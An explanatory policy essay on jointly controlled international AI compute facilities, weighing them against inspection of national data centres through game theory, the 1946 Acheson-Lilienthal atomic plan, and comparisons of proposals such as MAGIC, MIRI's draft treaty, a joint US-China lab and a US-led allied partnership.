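# Jointly Controlled International Compute Facilities as a Way to Bind States to AI Restraint

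## What jointly controlled compute is and what it is meant to bind

A jointly controlled compute facility, or joint facility, is one or more data centres in which no single state can start or continue a large AI workload unless other states consent. A workload is any program that runs on the facility's chips, such as one that trains a new model, carries out an experiment, or runs a finished model. Some writers on AI policy propose joint facilities as a way for rival states, above all the United States and China, to hold each other to an agreement to stop or slow work on the most capable AI systems.

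No joint facility exists as of December 2026, and diplomacy between the United States and China is at a much earlier stage. In mid-November they did not yet have even a working channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), a report from the US government broadcaster Voice of America.

### What goes into a model and what comes out

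A developer needs chips, data, algorithms and people to build a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. The chips are specialised processors, mostly graphics processors (GPUs), and "compute" is the calculating capacity they supply. The algorithms are the methods by which a program learns from the data, and the people are the researchers and engineers who know which methods work. During training, the program adjusts the model's weights, which are hundreds of billions of numbers or more, until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model to get outputs, which is called inference.

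*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars however many people use it, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users. Unlike a printed book, a sufficiently capable model could do research on its successor, so a state that only runs finished models may still be making progress toward more capable ones.

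Weights are the most valuable product of a training run. The model's outputs are also valuable because developers can use them to train other models. Staff also learn what worked and what failed, and physical security can't stop them from taking that knowledge out of the facility.

Chips are the easiest AI input to count and guard because they are physical objects. A chip sits in one place and does a limited amount of work per second, and whoever holds it can unplug it. Data, algorithms and weights can be copied almost effortlessly, and nobody has a good measure of a researcher's skill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) restates the standard argument that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable in ways that training data and model capabilities are not. Detectability is the most intuitive of these properties. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, a cluster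 of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips needs some 25 megawatts before cooling.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains how existing chips could be found: the largest data centres are as big as small cities and hard to hide, and chip firms' customer records lead to most of the rest. Plan A is a detailed scenario for a US-China agreement, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, but this figure comes from proponents, and no one has tried such a search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also prefers tracking chips to searching for secret facilities, because few firms make the chips, hidden data centres may be difficult to spot, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

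Ownership is also concentrated. According to the OECD-hosted essay, US firms controlled nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute in October 2025 and China controlled 15%. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could therefore cover most of it.

*The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that policy centres on compute because chips are easy to inspect and license under existing export controls, and that a model's performance comes from data, algorithms and compute together. This is a fair warning, since chips are not decisive just because they are easy to count. But the case for a joint facility needs only the weaker claim that no state can reach or pass the frontier without a great many chips, though better algorithms could weaken that claim too.

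*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that owners tend to restrict access to resources that are easy to meter and deny, and rarely pool them. Joint facilities, however, would require states to share the input they guard most closely.

### Why a promise is not enough

Suppose states A and B would each rather hold back together than race, because a race leaves no time to make the technology safe. The scores below are invented, and each cell lists A's score first.

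| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose states A and B each get 3 if both hold back on AI and 1 if both race. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. A does better by racing whatever B does, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1, though both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

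If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, A's best reply to a partner who holds back is to hold back too, and the only problem is doubt about whether B will do so. If A thinks that B will keep its word with probability *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should hold back when *p* is above one half. Reassurance is therefore enough in this version, but not when racing alone is worth 4.

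Much of the argument over AI agreements is about that one number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a likely cause of human extinction if developers build it with anything like present methods. Someone who believes this will think a state gains nothing by racing alone, while someone who expects the winner to control the superintelligence will value winning very highly. A has to worry about what B's leaders believe, whether or not they are right.

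A defection is a breach made to gain an advantage, and it can happen in secret from the first day. Scher and Thiergart consider the risk substantial because some states may see a strategic benefit in breaking an agreement. The side that kept the agreement would have little time to notice. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

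Defection can also come later and in the open. A government may promise sincerely today, but in three years it may be ahead or have a new leader who dislikes the bargain. Friedman objects to Plan A on this ground in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He writes that monitoring can help show whether a state has broken a rule, but it gives neither state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leadership and relative power change. A late breakout might also be more dangerous than an early one. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises the possibility that progress after a broken pause would be much faster than if there had been no pause.

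This is the commitment problem, in which both sides want the bargain but neither can make its own promise believable. A binding device is an arrangement that makes a promise believable by preventing a breach, revealing it or punishing it. A lock that needs two keys prevents a breach, inspectors reveal one, and sanctions punish one if someone is willing to impose them.

A device that reveals cheating has to catch it often enough to make honesty the better choice for A. With the values in the table, A's result falls from 4 to 1 if B resumes racing as soon as it catches A cheating. If B catches A in time with probability *d*, cheating is worth 4 − 3*d* to A, which is less than the 3 points for honesty once *d* exceeds one third. An inspectorate could achieve that rate. But if the prize for racing alone were 40 instead of 4, *d* would have to be about 95%.

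Detecting cheating is worth little once the cheating state has gained a meaningful advantage. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for warning signs that are reliable and appear before that point. The more a state could gain by cheating, the stronger the case for taking away its ability to cheat, which a joint facility is supposed to do.

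Some governments may not want a binding device, because a state that expects to stay ahead can try to keep its lead instead. Scher and Thiergart concede that strong export controls and very good security around model weights might let the United States do without international cooperation for a while.

### One test, four cases

A compute facility is joint if no single state could run a large workload there alone. If one state could, the facility is not joint, even if several states officially share it.

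The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues puts a number on "large" by forbidding training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure training). At roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a thousand H100s would reach that limit in about a month. A hall with 100,000 of them, the size planned for each of the European Union's five "Gigafactories", would reach it in about seven hours. So under a limit this strict, a control that takes a day to stop a run fails the test.

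"Could" refers to practical control, which legal title does not establish. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, notes that a government that claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily gain control of it. Control depends on enforcement power, the operating company's cooperation and existing international agreements.

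**A national data centre open to foreign inspectors** fails the test, because inspectors can report a forbidden run but cannot stop it. In Plan A, the two countries move their chips to licensed sites, and each may send auditors to the other's. The auditors can count chips and, with the right equipment, monitor what the chips are doing. Plan A also contains an arrangement that is harder to classify. As Forethought describes it, the United States puts nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. This technically meets the test, since the United States cannot carry on without Chinese consent. But it is a weak form of joint control, because the consent covers running the chips in general, and the operator may choose the workload as long as the messages arrive.

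**A shared research supercomputer for allies** usually fails too. Canada is joining EuroHPC, the European Union's network of supercomputers, according to TechSpot's *Europe and Canada team up in AI computing alliance* (2026). On 2 December 2026, seven European countries launched a non-profit laboratory, the European Future AI Initiative. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that they are considering contributing 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. The members would share time on public machines, but nothing in the plan stops the state that houses a machine from using the rest of its capacity as it likes.

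Allies could go further and build one large cluster. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership, modelled on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, that would buy the next generation of leading chips for frontier training. Even if every ally held a veto over the cluster, so that it passed the test, the veto would restrain only the allies and not a rival outside the partnership.

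**Two national data halls on one guarded site** are the borderline case. Suppose an American hall and a Chinese hall sit behind the same fence, each with its own staff and locks. Each state can run what it likes in its own hall, so the site is not jointly controlled, even though each side can easily see the other's power cables. If each state could also switch off the other's electricity or network, the site would qualify, because neither could keep a long computing run going if the other objected. Whether this works depends on how fast the switch acts and who can get at it.

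**One jointly operated cluster** counts as jointly controlled compute if the joint control covers everything that can start a run. That includes the software that assigns jobs to chips, the administrators' passwords, the doors and the power supply. If one state's engineers can bypass the approval system, the cluster is in effect a national one, even if other states help run it. Wasil and colleagues mention the most ambitious version, a joint international project that would do certain kinds of advanced AI development that the law prohibited everywhere else.

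The "mutually trusted data center" in Scher and Thiergart's work is a site where a verifier re-runs part of a state's declared workloads to check that the declaration was true. All parties must trust the site not to leak information about those workloads. It differs from jointly controlled compute because it is used for inspection, and the chips that do the main work can stay under national control.

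### What the states would hold back from

A joint facility is only a means of enforcement, and the agreement behind it could ask for quite different things.

The strictest form of restraint is a halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban's threshold is below the frontier of two years ago, though people could keep using existing models. A halt gives the operators of a joint facility a simple rule, which is to refuse every large training run, but it is hard to tell training from the inference that continues on the same chips. To help with this, Scher and Thiergart suggest wiring the chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and outside links that can carry text but are too slow for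 training across groups. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, but it has to rely on law, interviews and whistleblowers to enforce that ban, because researchers can do such work on a whiteboard, without a data centre.

A capability ceiling limits what models can do. Scher and colleagues distinguish this from a limit on compute because algorithms and data improve, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP some years from now will be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with that amount today. Enforcing a capability ceiling would therefore require testing each model, and Scher and Thiergart describe the science of such tests as still in its early stages. The key holders would also have to approve a training run before anyone knew what the resulting model could do.

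Under Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A joint facility could serve this aim by rationing chip-hours and raising the ration when its members agree that safety work has caught up, though they would have to negotiate each increase anew.

The last kind of restraint is a ban on particular uses, the only kind on which the United States and China have come close to an agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Joint facilities are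 poorly suited to enforcing such a ban, because a military that holds a copy of a model's weights can run the model on its own chips, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it. A joint facility could enforce the ban only on models whose weights had never left it.

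## Why run a facility jointly instead of inspecting national ones

A state gives up less by admitting inspectors than by taking part in a joint facility, because it keeps its data centres, staff and keys instead of losing sole use of the chips it values most. Anyone who proposes a joint facility therefore has to explain what inspectors cannot do. The best-known attempt to explain this dates from 1946 and concerns uranium.

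### The 1946 plan for atomic energy

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three industrial executives. After about seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, that a ban on atomic weapons offered no prospect of security if it relied on inspection alone.

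The consultants had begun by trying to make an inspection system work. But producing atomic energy for power involves mostly the same steps as producing it for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out what an operator meant to do with the product. A single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need about 300 inspectors, and they would have to check people as well as instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job made up of policing and auditing. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind and fail to recognise a new kind of plant. And a state that suspected its neighbour of cheating would have a reason to start a secret programme itself.

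The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, mine and refine them, run every plant that made material suitable for bombs, and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies would keep the rest, including medical uses, most research, and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel. Denatured fuel contains additives that make it useless for bombs until someone removes them. Barnard and colleagues estimated that a state that diverted the fuel from one such reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons.

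Ownership would make the remaining inspection much easier. If only the Authority could mine uranium, a national uranium mine would be a breach in itself, and nobody would have to prove what the uranium was for.

The Authority proposed in the 1946 plan could not have defended its plants against the countries hosting them. The consultants thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token, so they wanted the charter to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a strategic balance. A state that seized the plants on its soil would reveal its intentions, and other states could put similar plants within their own borders to the same use. The plan therefore left the means of making bombs within a state's reach, but it would have made a seizure obvious and left the state that tried it without much of a lead.

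Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and by the end of the year the talks had stalled. The two sides disagreed about the Security Council veto and about whether disarmament or controls should come first. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before controls began, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls worked. The consultants had left this question open. Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority started work, and the consultants wrote that the order of the steps might decide whether states accepted the plan.

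The Acheson-Lilienthal Report suggested putting raw materials under international control first, which would have opened Soviet territory to foreign geologists while the United States still had the only bombs. The Soviet Union was already well into its own bomb programme, which produced a successful test in 1949, and had little reason to stop while it was behind. A joint AI facility could cause the same dispute, since the United States has several times as many chips as China and one of them would have to hand over chips first.

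### The argument in four premises

With AI chips in place of uranium, the argument for joint operation runs as follows.

1. Inspection deep enough to reassure a rival may expose secrets that the inspected state cannot afford to lose.
2. Inspection can reveal a breach, but it leaves the violator holding the chips that make the breach worthwhile.
3. Joint operation puts those chips out of any single state's reach.
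4. The joint facility holds nearly all the compute that matters.

Either of the two complaints about inspection would be a reason to look for something better. But joint operation is better only if no single state can seize the facility and no large number of chips is held elsewhere. Otherwise, the members are still relying on each other's word, despite the trouble of running a facility together.

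The nuclear comparison has an important weakness, which is that AI has no good equivalent of denatured fuel. Barnard and colleagues could leave much of atomic energy in national hands because denatured fuel was hard to turn into a weapon, whereas most chips that run a finished model can also train a new one. The closest equivalent is wiring chips into small groups with slow links between them, but an engineer with physical access could presumably rewire them in far less than two years. A joint facility modelled on the Authority would therefore have to include a lot of ordinary commercial computing or leave many dangerous chips outside.

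### What inspectors learn along the way

States have often refused inspection even when they had nothing forbidden to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state may arm in secret and the other tries to find out. If the first state allows more access, the other is more likely to detect arming, but it may also learn where the first state is weak. An agreement therefore has to meet a transparency requirement, which sets a minimum level of inspection, and a security requirement, which sets a maximum. No agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

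For example, suppose states A and B have the same invented scores as before, so A stays honest only when B's chance *d* of catching it in time is above one third. Suppose also that B's inspectors learn more the deeper they look, so B gets 1 + *sd* if it breaks the agreement and exploits what they have found. B gets 3 by keeping the agreement, so A is safe only while *d* is below 2/*s*.

If *s* is 4, the ceiling is one half, so any detection rate between one third and one half will work. If *s* is 8, the ceiling is one quarter, and B becomes a threat to A before it can see enough to deter A from cheating. A larger prize can also rule out an agreement, because it raises the detection rate needed for deterrence. If racing alone is worth 40 points to A, *d* has to be about 95%, which is above the ceiling even when *s* is 4.

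Coe and Vaynman test the idea on several arms races. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed limits on large warships, which took years to build and which spies could count in the dockyards. They agreed no limits on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and nobody outside could tell which it was making. Inspectors could have told, but Britain did not want them because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and the Admiralty was relying on other countries not knowing this.

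Iraq is the clearest case. By 1996 it had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security. The United States was helping people who wanted to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off between proving compliance and protecting the regime, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. That conclusion relies heavily on one factor, since a US government already trying to remove Saddam might have found another reason for war. But recordings of his meetings show him and his officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

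Large data centres are easier to find than to inspect. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites can reliably identify facilities drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. But serving customers and training a successor model can look much the same from outside, and the machines an inspector would need to examine may also hold model weights, unpublished algorithms and military work. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

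The trade-off is not fixed, though. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles, then decided that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access and on a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. Politics can also change the trade-off. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that states that expect deception sometimes take a calculated risk on intensive verification when domestic politics are uncertain, for instance after a change of leader.

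The need to protect secrets doesn't clearly favour joint operation. Rival engineers who share a building and administer the same cluster will see at least as much as visiting inspectors. Barnard and colleagues openly accepted this, and expected that no secrets about atomic energy would remain once the Authority was fully at work. The members of a joint AI facility could likewise share everything that happens there, or they could use it only for work that isn't secret, such as running older models. If they want to keep secrets from each other inside the facility, they need instruments that check a workload without revealing it, and those instruments would also make inspection of national data centres more acceptable. A purpose-built joint site does keep foreigners away from military bases and other sensitive places, but so would a national data centre built far from them.

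The risk that inspection will expose a state's secrets is an obstacle to inspecting national facilities, but joint operation avoids it only for states willing to stop keeping those secrets.

### The case for leaving the chips in national hands

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the most thorough defence of verification. It argues that states could verify rules for computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, although not today. It reaches this conclusion even under assumptions that make verification harder. It assumes that developers can split one training run over many small data centres with little loss, and that better algorithms will quickly make a given number of chips more dangerous. It also assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, which a treaty may have to cover.

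In one of their schemes, states would install special-purpose verification hardware in their data centres and also build a data centre that all sides had checked, similar to the mutually trusted one Scher and Thiergart describe. Most of the chips could stay where they are. Nobody has built such a system at scale, so the five-year figure is an informed estimate. The hardware would also have to withstand a capable state's attempts to fool it.

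Scher and colleagues would not wait for all of that. Their draft agreement, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025, would bring AI chips together in monitored facilities, track new chips to ensure they go there too, and support separate verification efforts by the United States and China. Monitoring would cover clusters with as little computing power as 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it now, although advances in AI could weaken it.

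The most useful idea in Koopmanschap and Barten's draft is that chips whose use nobody can verify must be switched off, with monitors checking that they stay off. This largely answers the worry about secrets. A state can refuse to show a workload that is too sensitive, but then it cannot run it. An idle chip reveals almost nothing, and confirming that a machine is off is much easier than working out what it is computing. The rule would be expensive, and armed forces would surely ask for exemptions. But it means that verification need not require more inspection than states will accept, because the parties can always fall back on switching the chips off, which is both transparent and safe.

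Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, compared the enforcement measures in eight proposals and asked whether each would keep working as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. They divide the task into stopping violations at monitored facilities, preventing the diversion of new chips, and finding hidden ones. For monitored facilities, they expect that inspectors with continuous access and measurements on and around the chips would be enough. If doubts remain, a whole facility's power can be cut from a single point. If violations came to require fewer chips, this regime would cost more, but that alone would not defeat it, because it covers every chip. They consider hidden chips a much harder problem, but hidden chips would undermine a joint facility in the same way.

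This verdict on declared chips is a judgement about technical feasibility that no trial has tested. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, what would follow a violation, or who would run the regime. Their catalogue of measures does not include joint operation, but they excluded proposals that deal mainly with institutions, so we can infer little about its merits from the omission.

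Defenders of inspection also have a good reply to the complaint that a violator keeps its chips. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection gave away no secrets, an agreement would always be possible, even when the temptation to cheat was enormous and the other side could respond only slowly. If a state cheats under perfect inspection, its rival finds out at once and responds as slowly as it would have without an agreement. The rival ends up no worse off than if there had been no agreement, and until the breach both sides save the cost of racing. The possibility of an open breach is therefore no reason to prefer no agreement to an inspected one.

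Inspecting national facilities may also leave rivals time to respond to a violation. A hall of 100,000 H100s would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP within hours, but that limit is well below the frontier, and passing it would not give anyone a decisive advantage. Two of the eight proposals set their ceiling at 10^27 FLOP. The same hall would need about nine and a half months to reach that ceiling, which would give a rival time to protest, impose sanctions, restart its own programme, or threaten harsher action.

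### What joint operation adds if inspection works

If the advocates of inspection are right, monitors at national sites would already know what declared chips are doing. The advantage of a joint facility could then be the delay it adds between a government's decision to break the agreement and its first useful computing.

That delay is less useful if the host has more chips. With a million H100s instead of 100,000, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about a month, if the operator can make that many chips work together. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a large power could plausibly gather a million. Putting chips in a few big monitored sites makes them easier to watch, but it also gives the host large clusters that it can use as soon as it expels the monitors.

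Coe and Vaynman's result also depends on periods being short enough that a cheating state can gain only a little before the other side reacts. If AI systems could speed up AI research enough to make a lead of a few weeks permanent, this assumption would fail, and detection on the first day might come too late. The comparison with having no agreement would also fail, because a state that had kept its promise might have dismantled the teams and projects it needed to catch up. People who expect slower progress have much less reason to pay for the delay.

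Control of the power switch shows how little separates inspection from joint operation. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, and they write that centralisation lets "the operator" cut the power. If the operator answers to the host government, that government can refuse, and the monitors can report the refusal. If a rival state can cut the power and the host cannot quickly restore it, the site is already a joint facility, even if the treaty calls it a national one. An inspection regime is therefore strongest as a barrier when it includes some joint control. Shared control of the power supply might give states most of what they want without a shared staff or a shared cluster.

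Joint operation may also be verifiable sooner. Harack and colleagues rate agreements to pool resources for an international goal as verifiable today, but think rules for computing in national data centres need years of preparation. Members of a joint project see how the pooled resources are used, as members of the European Coal and Steel Community did. A joint facility might therefore serve as a stopgap, but the rating covers only whether members can check that nobody is misusing the pooled resources, not whether someone has kept a large stock of chips at home. A facility big enough to hold most of the world's frontier compute could also take years to build.

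Despite these gains, a joint facility creates a risk that inspected national sites do not. If two states put their chips in one place, a state that seizes the site gets both sets, whereas a state that keeps its own chips can still respond to a breach by the other. The 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal Report recommended spreading the Atomic Development Authority's plants across countries for this reason, and a single shared cluster lacks that protection. Unless its members can disable the cluster before an attacker can use it, a seizure could leave the losing state worse off than it would have been under inspection.

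## The proposals compared, from neighbouring data halls to one joint laboratory

A state's potential loss in a seizure depends on what it has put into the shared site, which varies widely between proposals. One would pool a single training cluster, while another would pool most of the world's frontier AI chips. Some proposals would slow AI development, while others would keep it at full speed or even accelerate it, because they mainly aim to stop rivals racing each other or to keep one alliance ahead.

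The proposals differ in who owns the chips, who operates them, which workloads they cover, who receives the results, and what they actually restrain. They give the least detail on ownership.

### One laboratory and a ban everywhere else

The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, has the simplest design. AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the work people do. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one facility, set up by treaty, as the only place in the world where anyone may develop advanced AI. Governments would forbid training runs elsewhere above a set size, and the paper suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4, released earlier that year, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, so the ban would have stopped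 companies from repeating a training run of that size.

The consortium would run the facility itself. It would recruit researchers from many countries, vet them, monitor their lifestyles, divide them into compartments and keep its machines off the internet. The member states would pay. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would own the chips.

MAGIC would work slowly by design. Its researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level and try to rebuild them in forms that people can understand and keep within known limits. If they could prove such a model safe, they would build a slightly more capable one; otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Members would first receive scientific advances like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. General-purpose systems and the income from them would come later. *Taking control* (2023) recommends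 the same institution and explains that it could take its time because a worldwide cap on everyone else's computing would let its researchers study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race.

MAGIC therefore restrains development both inside and outside the laboratory, but joint control provides only the restraint inside. The facility would hold only the chips it needs, and cloud companies and other owners would keep the rest. Governments would order cloud providers to refuse oversized runs, and the signatories would check each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this requires no new monitoring within each country, because providers already track the size of their customers' runs. That may work for developers that rent their chips, but a developer with its own data centre would be policing itself, and an intelligence agency with its own chips would be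 even harder to supervise. A state could break the ban with chips it already had at home, without touching the joint facility.

Hausenloy and colleagues recognise part of this problem. In the longer run, they would have members keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to supply chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to states that stayed out or broke the rules. An inspection regime would use the same tools, so MAGIC is best understood as an inspected ban with one exemption, for the joint laboratory itself.

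MIRI's draft treaty, described earlier, would impose the ban without the exempt laboratory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a ceiling on training and a lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of a model that already works. The smallest cluster the treaty covers, with 16 H100 chips, would need about six months to reach the lower ceiling at the speed assumed earlier.

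Adding a laboratory to the ban lets safety researchers keep working on strong models and gives governments something in return for signing. But the laboratory would go on producing more capable systems after everyone else had stopped, so anyone who captured it or stole its work would have a lead over every state that had obeyed. Hausenloy and colleagues have a similar worry, that MAGIC might discover how to get the same ability from a much smaller model. If that method leaked, someone could use it to make the largest existing models far more capable. They therefore propose vetting research before sharing it, even with signatories.

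Hausenloy and colleagues also compare MAGIC to the Montreal Protocol, under which countries replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. The comparison is too favourable to the proposal, because industry had substitutes for those chemicals. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence yet for safer kinds of AI, and that such systems would probably be less capable and less profitable than the ones they replaced.

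The paper allows for fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead of the single site, which would make more independent research possible but security harder. It also allows for a "compute bank" that would give outside users remote access to central chips while the operator monitored what they did.

### A laboratory that shares the lead

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) starts from the view that neither the United States nor China will give up advanced AI. Goldstein and Salib argue that a country that gives up weapons can spend the money on schools and hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also loses the medicines, inventions and wealth that the same models would have produced. They therefore call AI disarmament a "nonstarter".

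They don't want a race either. The winner might gain unassailable military dominance, and a state that saw itself losing would have reason to attack before that happened. Their proposal relies on the fact that software can be copied at almost no cost. If the leader gives its rival a copy of each new model, the rival catches up at once and neither gains a decisive advantage. But a mere promise to share would not be credible, because either state could keep its best model secret and hand over a worse one. They therefore want the two states to build their best models together.

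The laboratory, which they suggest calling OpenSeek, would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and it would have the world's largest stock of chips. It would train one base model, then train it further to make two versions, each adapted to one country's politics and values. The two states would also split inference compute roughly equally, because having the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies while its rival runs thousands.

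In the invented scores used earlier, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 4 for racing alone. Here "holding back" means having no rival national project, while AI itself continues to advance. The laboratory is meant to reduce the 4. If a secret project could get only slightly ahead of a model that both states already have, racing alone might score 2.5, and cooperation would become the better choice. Making racing pointless would be a real achievement, but nothing in the plan limits what the laboratory may build. Removing the fear of falling behind could give both states more time for safety work, if they chose to use it that way.

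This depends on the laboratory staying ahead of every national team. If each state receives the shared model, the laboratory's own progress helps its rivals, because a secret national team can start from that model and need only add the next improvement. If AI systems are by then doing much of the research, a small secret lead might grow quickly. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talent to keep the laboratory ahead. They mention regulatory support but do not say whether competing American companies would have to close or join, even though these companies own most of the chips.

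The equal split of inference would be a very large concession by the United States. By the October 2025 figures given earlier, US firms had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China had 15%. The American side could equalise the two stocks by handing over two-fifths of its compute to China or by switching off four-fifths of it. Building new chips for China alone would also work, but slowly. Goldstein and Salib call the split perhaps their most ambitious condition and do not say which of these methods they would use.

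They also do not specify who could stop a training run. The laboratory would be a joint facility in the sense used here if either government could stop one, but if only its managers could, the two states would be shareholders with no veto.

Belfield considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable". He points out that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the International Space Station could include rivals because their work had little military importance, whereas frontier AI is arguably a strategic asset and the risk of theft is very high. Goldstein and Salib argue instead that if both countries are supposed to advance together, it is useful for an American researcher to tell a Chinese colleague how something works. Better security would not settle this disagreement, because a government that wants a lasting lead will count every such conversation as a loss,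 while one that would accept parity has much less to fear.

### Keeping the lead inside an alliance

Belfield's own proposal is the US-led partnership mentioned earlier, which would include AI companies as well as allied democracies. It would build its clusters in the United States and use them for the largest training runs. Private contractors would do much of the work, while US security agencies would protect the sites and vet the staff. Belfield expects the US government to consult allies but make the decisions itself.

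The partnership fails the test for a joint facility because the United States could start and continue a run alone. Allies could complain, or leave and take their money, engineers and chipmaking equipment with them. Those responses may put considerable pressure on the United States, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry, but they would take effect much more slowly than withholding a key.

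Private developers outside the partnership would not be banned, but chipmakers would sell their newest products to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively, so other developers would have to use older chips or join. After each round of training, the partnership could sell its used chips to licensed companies or public agencies in member states and buy the next generation, which on current trends would happen every one to two years. The members would then own enough chips between them to repeat the previous frontier run.

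The partnership could run the finished models centrally and let users send requests over a network through an API, or it could send the model weights to the licensed organisations, which would adapt them and serve users in their own countries. Belfield compares sending out weights to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships low-enriched fuel to power stations. But reactor fuel needs a lot more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, while a recipient can copy model weights in minutes and may be able to remove their safeguards with little computing. He accepts that monitors would have to watch for both copying and dangerous fine-tuning.

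The project is meant to give the United States and its allies a clear lead. Belfield expects this lead to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, and he says a joint project would also reassure adversaries. The project would have to tell its members when it planned a large run and how much compute it would use, and it could share some of this information with other states. It would also be hard to secretly persuade many allies to support a surprise attack. I expect this would reassure China only a little if US agencies guarded every site and Washington made every important decision.

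Belfield scores private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five of them, including safety and legitimacy, but second on security and last on feasibility. These scores are his own judgement, and he compares the allied project only with other Western ones.

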